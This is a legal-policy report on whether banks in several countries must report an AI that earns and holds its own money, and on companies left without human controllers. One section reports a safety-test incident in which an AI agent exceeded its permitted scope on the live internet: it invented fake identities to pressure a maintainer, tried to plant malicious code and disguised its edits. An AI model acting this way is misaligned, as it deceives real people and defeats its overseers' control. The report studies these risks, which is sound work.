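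The sentence could be read broadly, to make any failed check reportable, or narrowly, to require a report only when the failure makes the bank suspect a crime. The narrower reading fits the text better, because the sentence refers to suspicions that arise from the failure and ties them to the preceding provision, which concerns crime and terrorism. Article 21 also requires a bank that cannot complete its checks to end the business relationship and "consider reporting", which would make little sense if every failure had to be reported. An AI with no identifiable human behind it is therefore more likely to lose its European account than to be reported, although many banks would both close the account and file a report.

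A European report can also delay the customer's transaction. Once the Regulation applies, a bank that suspects a transaction involves criminal proceeds or terrorist financing must hold it back until it has filed its report. The bank may then go ahead if the FIU doesn't instruct it otherwise within three working days. If an AI pays its cloud bill on the last possible day, this delay could interrupt the service its clients have paid for.

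### Unusual transactions in the EU

Article 34 of the Regulation requires a bank to examine the origin, destination and purpose of the money if a transaction is complex, is unusually large, follows an unusual pattern or lacks "an apparent economic or lawful purpose". The last phrase closely resembles the American provision on unexplained transactions, which, read broadly, can require a report without any suspicion of crime. In the EU, the same facts only require the bank to examine the transaction, and it reports if it then suspects a crime. The current directive similarly requires the bank to examine such transactions and monitor the customer more closely to decide whether the transactions appear suspicious.

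If the AI sent the $6,000 to a crypto exchange to fund a copy of itself, a European bank would have to find out where the money was going and why. If the signatory explained that the software was setting up a second copy to take on more clients, the bank might find this strange, but that alone would not justify a report. If nobody could explain the transfer, the bank would probably suspect that the account was handling someone else's money, and would report that suspicion. The two systems would therefore often lead to the same report, although the European bank must first suspect a crime.

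AI control can still count as evidence. Under Article 69, a bank bases its suspicion on the customer's characteristics, the size and pattern of transactions, the use of the funds and "any other circumstance" it knows of. It also compares the activity with what the customer told it. Before opening an account, it must obtain, where necessary, the customer's occupation and an estimate of the amounts involved. If a signatory described himself as a web designer earning $3,000 a month, a bank in Frankfurt would therefore find the same mismatch between his description and the account's activity as a bank in New York.

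The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) must issue guidelines on indicators of suspicious activity by 10 July 2027, and these could include signs that software runs an account. Banks would then look for those signs, but the guidelines cannot remove the Regulation's requirement of a suspicion of crime.

AMLA is also designing a common reporting form. Malta's FIU, the FIAU, notes in *AMLA Public Consultation* that suspicions now reach FIUs in different formats in different member states, which complicates cross-border cases. The consultation on the new format opened on 2 July 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *AMLA consults on draft ITS on the format for reporting suspicions* (2026). A field on the form for automated control would make cases involving it easier to find among the reports that banks file anyway, but it would not produce any new reports.

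The FIUs that receive banks' reports have the same limits as the banks, because the European Union's *Article 19 Establishment of the FIU* (2024) ties their work to money laundering, its predicate offences and terrorist financing, as FATF's standards do.

### The Dutch system

The Netherlands looks like the exception, because since the mid-1990s Dutch banks have reported "unusual" transactions and the FIU has decided which of them are suspicious. Under the Dutch anti-money-laundering act, the Wwft, a transaction is unusual if it meets one of a set of official indicators, so the everyday meaning of the word is a poor guide to what a bank must report. NOB's *Wwft na in werking treden implementatiewet vierde anti-witwasrichtlijn* reproduces the statutory definition.

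The objective indicators are fixed conditions that trigger a report even without suspicion. For banks, FIU-the Netherlands' *Banks* lists five, including a cash exchange of €10,000 or more and a credit or prepaid card payment of €15,000 or more. If the maintenance AI paid its $28,000 cloud bill by credit card, its Dutch bank would have to report the payment even if the purchase were entirely lawful, just as it would for a human customer.

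The subjective indicator depends on the bank's judgement. It covers a transaction that the bank "has reason to believe may be related to money laundering or terrorist financing", so a transaction that is merely peculiar does not meet it. An explanatory note in the official gazette (Staatsblad, 2019) describes the indicator in the same way, and FIU-the Netherlands' *Investment firms* gives identical wording for that sector. FIU-the Netherlands' *Transaction description now mandatory* tells reporters to explain on the reporting form why a transaction deviates from the normal and how it may be linked to laundering, a predicate offence or terrorist financing. A bank that wrote only "an AI appears to control this account" would not have explained the possible link to crime.

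The Dutch system differs in that a bank has only to believe that a link may exist. Bureau Financieel Toezicht supervises notaries and accountants under the same act, and its guidance, *Annex 1 Examples of the subjective indicator for reporting unusual transactions*, explains that the institution's role is to establish that a transaction is unusual. FIU-the Netherlands gives customers who refuse to identify themselves as an example of a subjective report. A Dutch bank might therefore report version B after one unanswered email, while an American bank would still be looking for an explanation.

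The FIU then analyses these reports and declares a transaction suspicious if it finds sufficient investigative interest or clear links to laundering, predicate offences or terrorist financing. FIU-the Netherlands' *2025 Annual review* (2026) counts 3,055,362 reports of unusual transactions in 2025, 60% from objective indicators and 40% from the subjective one. In the same year the FIU declared 92,043 transactions suspicious, or about three for every hundred reports, though this ratio is rough because the FIU may declare a transaction suspicious long after the bank reported it. Subjective reports were much more useful, supplying 87% of the suspicious transactions that came from the FIU's own investigations.

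Reports about an honest AI would probably remain among the other 97%. In 2025, just over half of the suspicious transactions (47,047) came from matching reports against people whom investigators had already registered as suspects. An AI with no criminal associates would not produce a match unless its signatory did. Otherwise, the FIU would have to find the AI's transactions through its own analysis, notice that no human was in charge, and connect them with a crime. Until then, the bank's report would stay in a database where analysts could find it if they later had a reason to search, whereas in a country where the bank never filed, there would be no report to find.

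The Netherlands has also had trouble with requiring reports on whole categories of transactions. In 2019 the government abolished an objective indicator for transactions linked to high-risk countries. According to the Staatsblad, it based the decision on figures from the Dutch banking association that pointed to an increase of 96%. Banks still had to report such a transaction if they thought it might involve laundering or terrorist financing. An indicator for AI-controlled accounts could cause the same problem if many ordinary customers let software make their payments.

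Dutch institutions now report unusual transactions, but they will report suspicious ones instead when the EU Regulation takes effect. A presentation by the Dutch financial markets regulator (AFM, February 2026) lists this among the main changes. *EU AML framework alert reporting obligation shifting from unusual to suspicious transactions*, by the consultancy Projective Group, explains that institutions will then have to decide whether a transaction is suspicious. A Dutch policy paper, *Overzicht lastenluwe implementatiekeuzes AML-pakket*, describes the effect on their workload as uncertain, partly because it depends on indicators from AMLA, the EU's anti-money-laundering authority. The change is likely to mean fewer reports of an AI's earnings on weak grounds.

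### Doubt about identity in Australia

Australia's Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism Financing Act 2006 has the widest trigger of the five. Section 41 requires a firm to report to AUSTRAC, the national FIU and regulator, in several situations, only some of which involve laundering or terrorism. For example, a firm must report if it suspects on reasonable grounds that a customer, or someone acting as the customer's agent, is not who they claim to be, even if it does not suspect that the money comes from crime. It normally has three business days to report after forming the suspicion.

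Another Australian ground for reporting covers information that may be relevant to investigating tax evasion, or to investigating or prosecuting an offence against federal, state or territory law. This is wider than the British test because it applies even if the offence produced no money. A bank with evidence that a business had broken a licensing law might have to report it, even if the bank did not think the business's income was criminal property.

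Parliament overhauled the Act in 2024. Most of the changes for existing firms took effect on 31 March 2026, and lawyers, accountants and estate agents came under the regime on 1 July. The reforms mainly changed risk assessment, customer checks and the range of businesses covered, and they appear to have left the identity ground unchanged.

The identity ground fits version C exactly. The bank would have to report even if it had checked all 25 clients and was sure that each had received honest work. Neither the UK nor Canada has an equivalent ground, and the EU's closest equivalent is its provision on failed customer checks.

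Version B is harder. The signatory is a real person who passed the checks under his own name, so he is who he claims to be. The bank might argue that the AI impersonates him whenever it logs in or answers a message as him. That argument is reasonable given the rule's purpose, which is to let the authorities know who is behind an account. It fits the rule's wording less well, because the wording refers to a person who claims to be somebody else, and the AI is not a person. If the signatory agreed to let software use his login, it is also doubtful that anyone has made a false claim about his identity.

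The identity ground is also limited to false claims, so it would not cover an AI that told the bank openly what it was. Such an AI would almost certainly fail the bank's customer checks and never get an account, but the bank would have no reason to report it for lying. The Australian rule therefore applies to an AI because it deceives the bank, not because nobody controls it.

### National security in Canada

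Canada's reporting duty is closer to the British one. Its Proceeds of Crime (Money Laundering) and Terrorist Financing Act requires a bank to report a completed or attempted transaction if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that it is connected with a money-laundering or terrorist-financing offence or, since August 2024, with sanctions evasion. Reports go to FINTRAC, the Canadian FIU. The bank needs facts that would support the suspicion, so a hunch is not enough.

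FINTRAC's power to pass information on is wider than the bank's duty to report. If FINTRAC has reasonable grounds to suspect that information would be relevant to threats to the security of Canada, it must disclose specified details to the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS). Those threats, defined in the statute governing CSIS, include espionage, sabotage, covert foreign interference, serious political violence and attempts to overthrow the government.

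The security purpose applies only to information FINTRAC already has. A bank that thought an AI was endangering Canada by building up lawful income would not have to file a report for that reason. It would need grounds to suspect one of the three kinds of offence. However, FINTRAC also receives some reports because of a transaction's size, and details from those could reach CSIS even if no bank had suspected anything.

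Suppose a Canadian bank reports version B because it believes the signatory has lent his account to criminals. FINTRAC's analysts work out that the clients are genuine and that an AI makes every decision. They could send the details to CSIS if they had reason to suspect that a foreign state was secretly using the AI to gather its clients' data. If the AI worked for itself, nothing in the definition would clearly apply. To let FINTRAC send the details in that case, Canada would have to add loss of control over AI systems to its list of threats or interpret the existing list very broadly.

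Other countries also send financial intelligence to their security services. FIU-the Netherlands, for example, makes suspicious transactions available to intelligence and security services as well as to investigators. Canada's statute sets a separate security test for disclosure, which makes it a useful model for anyone who wants an FIU to share information about AI, but what banks report would also have to change.

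### The maintenance business abroad

The table shows how each country's suspicion-based reporting duty applies to the three versions of the business, assuming that the clients are real and that the AI has committed no offence, except possibly in opening or using the account.

| Regime | Version A: a human owner supervises | Version B: a real signatory exercises no control | Version C: the identity is false or borrowed |
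|---|---|---|---|
| UK | No report | Report if the facts give reasonable grounds to suspect laundering | Report likely, because a false name suggests laundering; doubtful if the bank knows the income is honest |
| EU, from July 2027 | No report | Examine anything unusual; report if a suspicion of crime results | Report if the deception is itself a serious enough offence, or if failed checks lead to a suspicion of crime |
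| Netherlands, until July 2027 | No report unless a payment meets an objective indicator | Report if laundering seems possible, even on weak evidence | Report very likely |
| Australia | No report | Identity ground probably not met; another ground may apply | Report on the identity ground alone |
| Canada | No report | Report if there are reasonable grounds to suspect laundering, terrorist financing or sanctions evasion | Report likely, but the false name is only evidence of a listed offence |

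Australia comes closest to reaching lawful AI activity, because in version C its banks must report even if they are certain the money is clean. British law is less clear on the same facts. Opening an account in a false name may be a crime, but the clients paid for maintenance, so their money is hard to describe as the benefit of that crime. The EU's wording avoids this difficulty because it covers activities related to a crime as well as the proceeds of one.

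In version B, a Dutch bank is more likely than an Australian one to file a report, at least until July 2027, because Dutch banks can report unresolved doubts. But if the signatory gives the bank a true and complete explanation, the doubt disappears, and none of the five regimes requires a report on the AI's control of the account.

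## What incidental crimes would make an AI's earnings reportable?

A bank may have to report an AI that earns its money through honest work, because the AI or someone involved with it may break a law along the way. The offence a bank is most likely to discover is the use of a false identity to open the account, which in the US normally requires a suspicious activity report (SAR) even if all the income is lawful. Most of the other likely offences leave little trace in a bank's records, and some may not be crimes if no human intended them.

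### The likely offences

In each case in the table, the maintenance AI does real work for real clients, and somebody breaks one law in the process. The last column gives the US position for amounts above the reporting threshold.

| Offence | Who the offender would be | What the bank could see | Is a SAR due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False identity or false statements at account opening | Whoever supplied the false details or helped an AI to do so | Forged documents, details that don't match, a complaint from the real owner of the name | Yes, once the bank has reason to suspect it |
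| Use of stolen passwords or computing | Whoever stole them or knowingly let the AI use them | Very little, except perhaps a software business with no computing bill | Only if outside information reaches the bank |
| Theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | The employee or intruder who took them, and anyone who knowingly runs the copy | Nothing in the payments | Almost never |
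| Unlicensed money transmission | Whoever runs the business | Money arriving from many people and leaving for others | Yes, if the pattern fits and the bank finds no licence |
| Deceiving clients about who does the work | Whoever made or approved the claim | Complaints and demands for refunds | Only if the complaints suggest fraud |
| Unpaid tax | Whoever the law treats as owner of the income | No tax payments, which proves little | Seldom |
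| Sanctions breach | The person or company that deals with a sanctioned party | The names and countries of payers and payees | Yes, if the bank suspects a violation |

A US bank need not tie its suspicion to a particular predicate offence, but the list of those offences determines whether money counts as criminal proceeds under the main laundering statute, 18 U.S.C. 1956. In govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, the government's online copy of federal criminal law, the list includes computer fraud, false loan or credit applications, copyright infringement and breaches of the law behind most US sanctions. It also includes almost every offence in the federal racketeering statute, among them wire fraud (obtaining money or property by deception through electronic communications). *Money Laundering* (2026), a Congressional Research Service guide written for Congress, says mail fraud,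 wire fraud and drug dealing account for the vast majority of prosecutions under section 1956. If somebody uses an AI to cheat people online, wire fraud is the most likely charge.

18 U.S.C. 1960 punishes running an unlawful money transmitting business, for example one without a required state licence. It is unlikely to cover an AI that accepts stablecoins for its own work and spends them on its own bills, because the AI is not moving anyone else's money. Allen and colleagues note that FinCEN's 2013 guidance classes firms that exchange or administer virtual currency as money transmitters, but not people who only use it. That would change if the AI began to hold or forward payments for others. Mao and colleagues describe a protocol in which a client's payment sits in escrow until a separate "evaluator agent" has assessed the work. An AI that ran such an escrow for other businesses would be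 much closer to a money transmitter than one that only received its own fees through it.

Deceiving clients is a more likely offence, since some would pay less, or nothing, for work they knew software had done. Doing the work well may not be a defence. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the US Supreme Court upheld the wire-fraud convictions of a contractor who won public painting jobs by lying about using a disadvantaged supplier, even though the state got its painting done. A lie that matters to the buyer's decision can be fraud even if the liar didn't intend the buyer to lose money. If a person knowingly put a false promise of "human engineers" on the maintenance business's website, payments from clients who relied on it could be the proceeds of fraud. Simply not mentioning the AI is much less likely to be a crime.

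Unpaid tax is a weaker reason to report the earnings than it looks. An AI owes no tax because it is not a person, so in version B the tax authority would probably pursue the signatory for tax on the $144,000 annual surplus. Criminal tax evasion in the US requires wilfulness, so a signatory who has forgotten about the account may owe tax and penalties without being guilty of evasion. The bank could see that no tax payments leave the account, but he might pay from a different one.

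Banks can notice a sanctions breach much more easily, because they already compare the parties to a payment with official lists. If one of the 25 clients were a sanctioned company, the bank would probably catch the payment even if it knew nothing about the AI.

### AI agents and false identities in 2026

The best evidence on how readily an AI might invent an identity comes from a test that went wrong. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models, was testing agents on a cybersecurity challenge in simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models on two of these networks, including 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and it had switched off the developers' misuse filters so that it could measure what the models could do.

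In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them across nine runs, about 21% of its total runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, 3% of its total. These rates are a poor guide to how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere, partly because the runs influenced each other. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent.

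That agent was trying to slip malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to pressure one of them. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* (2026) reports that one fake account claimed to have checked the code and found no malware, and another thanked it for the independent review. When somebody publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The episode lasted 34.5 hours. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

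Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI says it did so because it kept looking for ways to finish a hard task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible to finish within its intended scope, but agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed. AISI also says it had not specifically told agents to stay off the open internet. But according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents caught in new breaches when tested*, OpenAI said that both of its model's actions involved using the internet in ways the instructions had forbidden.

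Other incidents that summer involved intrusion, which is closer to the stolen-access offences in the table. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, on the day of AISI's announcement, OpenAI disclosed two more cases of its models escaping tests, and that an agent had broken into a real website. Daily Sabah describes a separate OpenAI incident in which Irregular, an outside testing firm, mistakenly left agents connected to the internet. Anthropic had disclosed a similar mistake the week before.

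An AI that needs a bank account must get past the bank's identity check. The AISI case shows that an agent can respond to an obstacle by inventing people, but not that an agent running a business would do so. None of the agents was earning money or applying for a bank account. They were assigned to break into a simulated system, whereas a maintenance business earns its fees by doing what its clients ask. The models also ran without the filters normally used in commercial products. A GitHub account requires little more than an email address, while a bank may ask for a passport and a live image of a face. The tests are therefore little guide to how often an earning AI would try to fool a bank, and even less to how often it would succeed.

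It is also unclear what the agent understood. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, told reporters that Mythos had acted "with apparent awareness that it was targeting a real person". But AISI said it could not yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. Knowing what the agent understood would still not settle whether anyone had committed a crime.

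### Is there a crime if no human meant it?

Most serious offences require a prohibited act and a guilty mind, such as knowledge or an intention to defraud. An AI is not a legal person, so a court cannot convict it, and criminal law does not treat a program's internal workings as a guilty mind. If an AI opened an account under a false name and no human knew about it or wanted it, there might be no fraud in the legal sense.

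The same gap could then affect whether the money counts as the proceeds of crime. According to a criminal-law textbook chapter from Oxford University Press, UK prosecutors in a laundering case must first establish that the property is the product of criminal conduct. Under the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*, it doesn't matter who carried out that conduct. The more natural reading is that there must be a thief but the prosecutor doesn't have to identify them, although a prosecutor might argue that "who" includes software.

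In the US, section 1956 requires that the money come from a listed offence and that the person moving it know it represents the proceeds of some felony. If an AI took the money and moved it, and no human knew about either act, neither condition would be met.

The simplest of several answers lawyers could offer is that a human is nearly always involved, because someone installed the software, lent his name or ignored the warnings. The Congressional Research Service explains that American courts let a jury infer knowledge when a defendant intentionally avoided confirming what was going on. The signatory in version B could be in this position if he chose not to open complaints from defrauded clients, but not if he had simply forgotten the account. Even if he knew, he might argue that he did not "conduct" the payments, since one appeals court has held that a person does not conduct transfers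 he neither starts nor takes part in.

A human can also become guilty later. Under English law, someone who acquires property innocently can steal it by deciding to keep it after learning that it belongs to someone else. If the signatory discovered that his software had been draining strangers' accounts and kept the money, he would be guilty of theft from then on.

Another possible answer is the doctrine of innocent agency. If a man sends a young child to take a wallet, the law treats the man as the thief. American federal law reaches a similar result through 18 U.S.C. 2(b), which punishes anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be an offence if he did it himself. An AI fits the child's role quite well, so an owner who told it to open accounts in false names would be guilty of whatever offence that was. But the doctrine only attributes the act to someone who has the guilty mind. It would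 not cover a developer who told an AI to earn its own running costs and never imagined that it would forge a passport. After the incidents of 2026, a developer would find it harder to claim that he couldn't have foreseen such a crime. Ignoring the risk might show recklessness, but fraud generally requires intent.

Strict liability offences, which mostly concern licences, registration and filing, require no proof of intent. The Treasury can also impose civil fines for sanctions breaches without proving that the offender knew about them, and an operator can break section 1960 without knowing that his business needed a state licence. But someone must still have done the act or owed the duty. In version B that could be the signatory, who may have had to register the business or file a tax return, while in version C there may be no such person. Strict liability also matters more in the UK, where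 any offence can produce criminal property, than under section 1956, where most of the listed crimes require knowledge or intent.

The low standard of suspicion matters more than any of these doctrines to a bank deciding whether to report. When a compliance officer finds a forged passport on file, the ordinary explanation is a human fraudster, and she would need very unusual evidence to rule one out. Even if she had that evidence, the law is unsettled on whether an AI's deception is somebody's offence, so the deception could reasonably count as a "possible violation". The lack of a guilty mind would therefore prevent few SARs. It would cause more difficulty later, when an investigator looked for someone to charge or a prosecutor tried to show that the money was criminal.

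### Does a false name taint honest revenue?

A US bank that reports the false name in version C must then decide whether the 25 monthly payments are also suspicious. If the lie at account opening turned all later income into criminal proceeds, every payment would be suspicious, even if the maintenance was done well. This question matters even more in the UK, where the duty to report depends on criminal property.

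Section 1956 defines proceeds as property "derived from or obtained or retained, directly or indirectly, through" unlawful activity, including gross receipts. Congress added that definition in 2009, after a divided Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Santos* that the word could mean only profits. If the definition covers the maintenance business, it covers all $40,000 a month, not just the $12,000 surplus.

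The fees are arguably tainted because the AI could not have collected them without the account, and so obtained them indirectly through the lie. Money from a lawful source can also become proceeds, because the definition covers money "retained" through a crime. The Congressional Research Service cites *United States v. Yusuf* (2008), in which a federal appeals court held that taxes a business kept by mailing false returns were the proceeds of mail fraud, even though the business had earned the money lawfully.

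But in *Yusuf* the fraud let the business keep money it owed the government. The court compared this to a bankrupt hiding assets from his creditors, who also had a right to the property. In version C neither the bank nor the clients have such a claim, because each client paid about $1,600 and received the maintenance. The false name affected where the money went but not whether the work had earned it. On the better reading, a false name alone does not taint honest revenue, although the word "indirectly" could support the opposite view.

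The first step in the argument for taint is also weaker than it seems. Fraud charges usually require an attempt to get money or property from someone. Unlike a customer who lies to get a loan, one who lies to open an ordinary deposit account for his own earnings may not be trying to take anything from the bank. The case would be stronger if he used a forged passport, because fraud with identity documents is on the racketeering list. It would be stronger still if the AI's earnings legally belonged to its developer and the false name hid them, because the developer would then have a claim to the money, as in the bankruptcy example.

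Other offences in the table taint revenue more directly. If somebody stole the model's weights, all the income from running them arguably derives from the theft. If the AI used hijacked computers, it would avoid its $28,000 monthly cloud bill, and a prosecutor could argue that it kept that money through crime. This is easier to argue in the UK, because the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* treats anyone who gains a financial advantage from criminal conduct as having obtained a sum of equal value. The bank is also least able to detect these offences.

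Spending criminal proceeds is generally laundering under section 1956 only if the spender has a further purpose, such as hiding the money or promoting more crime. One appeals court has held that paying the ordinary bills of an otherwise legitimate business may not show such a purpose, even if the business often commits fraud. Another treated a clinic's rent as promoting its fraud on the Medicare health programme. A companion offence, 18 U.S.C. 1957, requires no further purpose and prohibits depositing or spending more than $10,000 in proceeds of a predicate offence. A person who knowingly used such proceeds to pay a cloud bill above that amount could violate it with a single payment.

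Under American law, lawfully earned money can also be laundered. Sending funds into or out of the US with the intent to promote a predicate offence is laundering under section 1956, whatever their source. If a human used $6,000 of the AI's lawful earnings to buy stolen passwords from a seller abroad, the transfer could be laundering.

UK money laundering offences do not generally cover clean money that is later used for crime. In the Supreme Court judgment *R v GH*, Toulson (2015) explained that property must already be criminal, because of some separate conduct, before anyone can launder it, and that the offences are "not aimed at the use of clean money" for crime.

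The definition of criminal property is nevertheless broad in another way. Under the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*, a person benefits from criminal conduct if he obtains property "as a result of or in connection with" it, even if the property is also connected with something else. A client's payment could be connected with both the honest maintenance and the dishonestly opened account. On those words alone, the argument that the payment is tainted is stronger in the UK than in the US.

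*R v GH* favours the opposite conclusion. A man opened two bank accounts just before a fraudster launched a fake motor-insurance website, and customers paid £417,709 into one and £176,434 into the other for cover that did not exist. The Supreme Court held that the money became criminal because the fraudster had cheated the customers, not because of the arrangement to use the man's accounts. In version C nobody has cheated the clients, so the main reason for calling the money criminal is missing. The judgment isn't direct authority, since it did not depend on a lie told to the bank, but it suggests that UK courts would look at how the money was earned before asking how the account was opened.

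If the business had lied to its clients, the closest precedent would be the UK Supreme Court's *R v Andrewes* (2022). Jon Andrewes became chief executive of a hospice by inventing university degrees and work experience, then did the job well for about ten years. After he pleaded guilty to offences covering this job and two others, the Crown tried to confiscate his after-tax earnings of £643,602.91. The court held that taking everything would be disproportionate because his employers had received real services. It set the figure at £244,568, the difference between what he earned and what he would have earned honestly, although he had only £96,737.24 available to pay. The court made an exception for services that are themselves illegal to provide, such as operations performed by an unqualified surgeon. An AI that practised medicine would therefore be in a much worse position than one that maintained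 software.

*Andrewes* concerned confiscation after a conviction, where the order must be proportionate. The definition of criminal property that governs reporting has no such requirement, so a British bank that suspected a fraud on the clients could not subtract the value of the maintenance before deciding whether it had to report.

### How far incidental crime closes the gap

In version B, incidental crimes do little to make the earnings reportable. The signatory used his real name, so he didn't commit the most visible offence unless he lied about what the account was for. He may have failed to declare the income, or the website may have misled clients, but neither follows from an AI being in control. If the business pays its tax, rents its computing and tells clients that software does the work, there may be no offence for the bank to suspect.

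Incidental crime covers much more of version C, because an AI with no human behind it can hardly pass a bank's identity checks without a false or borrowed name. But if a US bank discovered the false name, it would report identity fraud. Unless the bank also worked out that an AI was running the account, FinCEN would have no reason to separate that report from other identity-fraud reports.

The offence that makes version C reportable depends on a firm asking for a name. An AI that kept its earnings in a self-hosted wallet would not have to give one, so it could hold the same money without committing the offence.

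## Who is the customer when a company has no human controller?

The company is legally the bank's customer, whoever or whatever runs it, so an AI that kept its money in a company's account would not need a false name. US banks must also record at least one human behind most companies, with no exception for companies that nobody controls. The bank would probably have the name of someone who used to run the company, or of a nominee, someone who lends their name but leaves the decisions to others. FinCEN has no register of US company owners to check that name against, because it permanently ended ownership reporting by US companies in August 2026.

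### How a US bank identifies a company's owners

FinCEN's customer due diligence (CDD) rule has applied to new company accounts since May 2018. eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers* sets out the rule's two tests. The ownership test requires a bank to identify each individual, "if any", who directly or indirectly owns 25% or more of the company. The control test requires it to identify "a single individual with significant responsibility to control, manage, or direct" the company, such as a chief executive or managing member. A company can therefore have between zero and four people named under the ownership test, but it must have one named under the control test. Nonprofit corporations are subject only to the control test.

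The ownership test counts stakes held through intermediate companies. In an example from FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026), a woman owns 20% of the customer through one company and 16⅔% through another. The total of 36⅔% makes her a beneficial owner, although neither holding would be enough alone.

The bank gets these names from the person who opens the account, who certifies them to the best of his knowledge. It then verifies each named person's identity, for which a photocopy of a driving licence can be enough, but this doesn't confirm that the person runs the company. According to FinCEN, a bank need not investigate the ownership structure and may rely on what the company's representative says, unless it knows facts that would reasonably call the information into question.

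The rule covers corporations, limited liability companies (LLCs), general partnerships and similar entities. It doesn't cover people who open accounts on their own behalf, so it doesn't apply to version B of the maintenance business, where the signatory opened the account in his own name. If he had instead formed an LLC and the company had opened the account, the bank would record him under both tests because he would be the company's sole owner and managing member.

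Before February 2026, a bank had to repeat its check of a company's owners each time the company opened another account, although it could reuse the old answers if the customer confirmed them. FinCEN relaxed this requirement by order on 13 February. A bank that uses the relief must identify the owners when the company first becomes a customer, when the bank learns facts that cast doubt on the earlier information, and when its own risk procedures call for it. The relief is optional, as NCUA's notice to credit unions, *FinCEN Order Amends Requirement to Identify and Verify Beneficial Owners* (2026), also indicates.

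The relief gives a bank one fewer chance to notice that the human running a company has left. If the signatory abandoned the LLC to its AI in the second year, and the company then opened a savings account for its reserve, the bank would have needed someone to confirm that he was still in charge before the relief. Now it can rely on the original answer unless it has reason to doubt it. Routine reviews of existing accounts don't replace that check, because FinCEN does not require banks to update ownership information during them without a specific concern about risk.

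### The rise and repeal of ownership reporting

Banks collect owners' names for their own files. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021 to give the government a record as well. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirements* (2022) implemented the Act by requiring companies to report their beneficial owners and the individuals who filed the papers to create or register the company. The duty began on 1 January 2024 and covered about 32 million companies, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*.

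Most existing companies had until 1 January 2025 to report, but lawsuits disrupted the deadline. According to Land Line's *BOI reporting*, an article for truck owner-operators, a district court blocked the Act on 3 December 2024, an appeals court revived it on 23 December, and another panel of the appeals court suspended it again on 26 December. The duty to report returned in February 2025. *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism, Digital Assets* (Oaks and Lenahan-Pfahlert, 2026) notes that a federal appeals court upheld the Act's constitutionality in December 2025. By then the Treasury had abandoned most of the reporting requirement.

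The Treasury announced on 2 March 2025 that it would not enforce the Act against US citizens or domestic companies. On 26 March FinCEN issued an interim rule that exempted every company formed in the US. Foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report, but not about their American owners. Bisanz and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 companies still had to report, roughly one in 1,600 of the original total.

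FinCEN made the exemptions permanent in a final rule issued on 11 August 2026, which took effect three days later. The rule also ended foreign companies' duty to name Americans who had helped them register. In the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the old reporting duty a burden on millions of law-abiding business owners and said that national security would not suffer. FinCEN also promised to delete what US persons had already reported.

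On 27 October, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn both rules and stop the deletion of data. Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Trump Administration’s Gift to Fraudsters and Tax Cheats* (2026) presents the Act as a tool for catching money launderers. The states argue that Congress did not authorise FinCEN to exempt more than 99.9% of the companies the Act covered, according to National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN’s Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions*. They also point out that a foreign company can avoid reporting by doing business in America through a US subsidiary. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* says that the exemptions remain in force during the case and that it is unclear whether FinCEN has begun deleting data.

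FinCEN therefore has no up-to-date register of who owns or controls US companies, who filed the papers to form them, or which Americans own foreign companies registered in the US. Once the deletion is complete, it will also have lost the information companies gave it before March 2025. Banks still have names for their own customers, but FinCEN tells them to keep the certification form rather than send it in. An investigator can get the name from the bank, but must first know which bank to ask.

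The register would not have identified AI-run companies by itself. Companies had to name individuals and supplied the names themselves, so an AI-run company would have appeared under a human name like any other. The register could still have helped indirectly. If one man had lent his name to 300 companies at 40 banks, each bank would have seen only a few of them, but a search of the register could have found them all.

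### How a company could lose its human controller

Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued in 2014 that existing law allows software to run an LLC that has no members (owners). A person forms an LLC as its only member, adopts an operating agreement (the contract that governs the company) that commits it to do whatever a program decides, and then withdraws. If the company survives the withdrawal, it can own property and make contracts, and nobody inside it can overrule the program. According to Brensing (2026) in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, the argument depends on the statutes not expressly requiring human agency.

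Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted that the method could work and saw it as a serious danger. His article *Algorithmic Entities* argued that programs could lawfully control most kinds of company in most countries, so closing the LLC route in one state would achieve little. A company can move its registration to a more permissive place, and states that earn registration fees have a reason to be permissive. He expected such companies to do best in crime, where having no human to imprison is the greatest advantage. An honest maintenance business worried him less, but his observation that governments, particularly in the US, cannot tell who controls the companies they register applies to honest companies too.

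Brensing lists the Corporate Transparency Act among the reforms that have partly met LoPucki's concerns, but since the August rule the Act no longer does so for companies formed in the US. Brensing also finds that no jurisdiction has passed a law aimed specifically at companies formed for algorithms.

Some states have made it easier for software to manage a company. In 2021, Wyoming passed a law that lets an LLC register as a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), a group that makes and carries out decisions through programs on a blockchain. The LLC can give these programs, called smart contracts, a role in its management. Vermont, Tennessee and Utah have related laws. A smart contract normally follows fixed rules, but those rules could require it to carry out whatever an AI decides.

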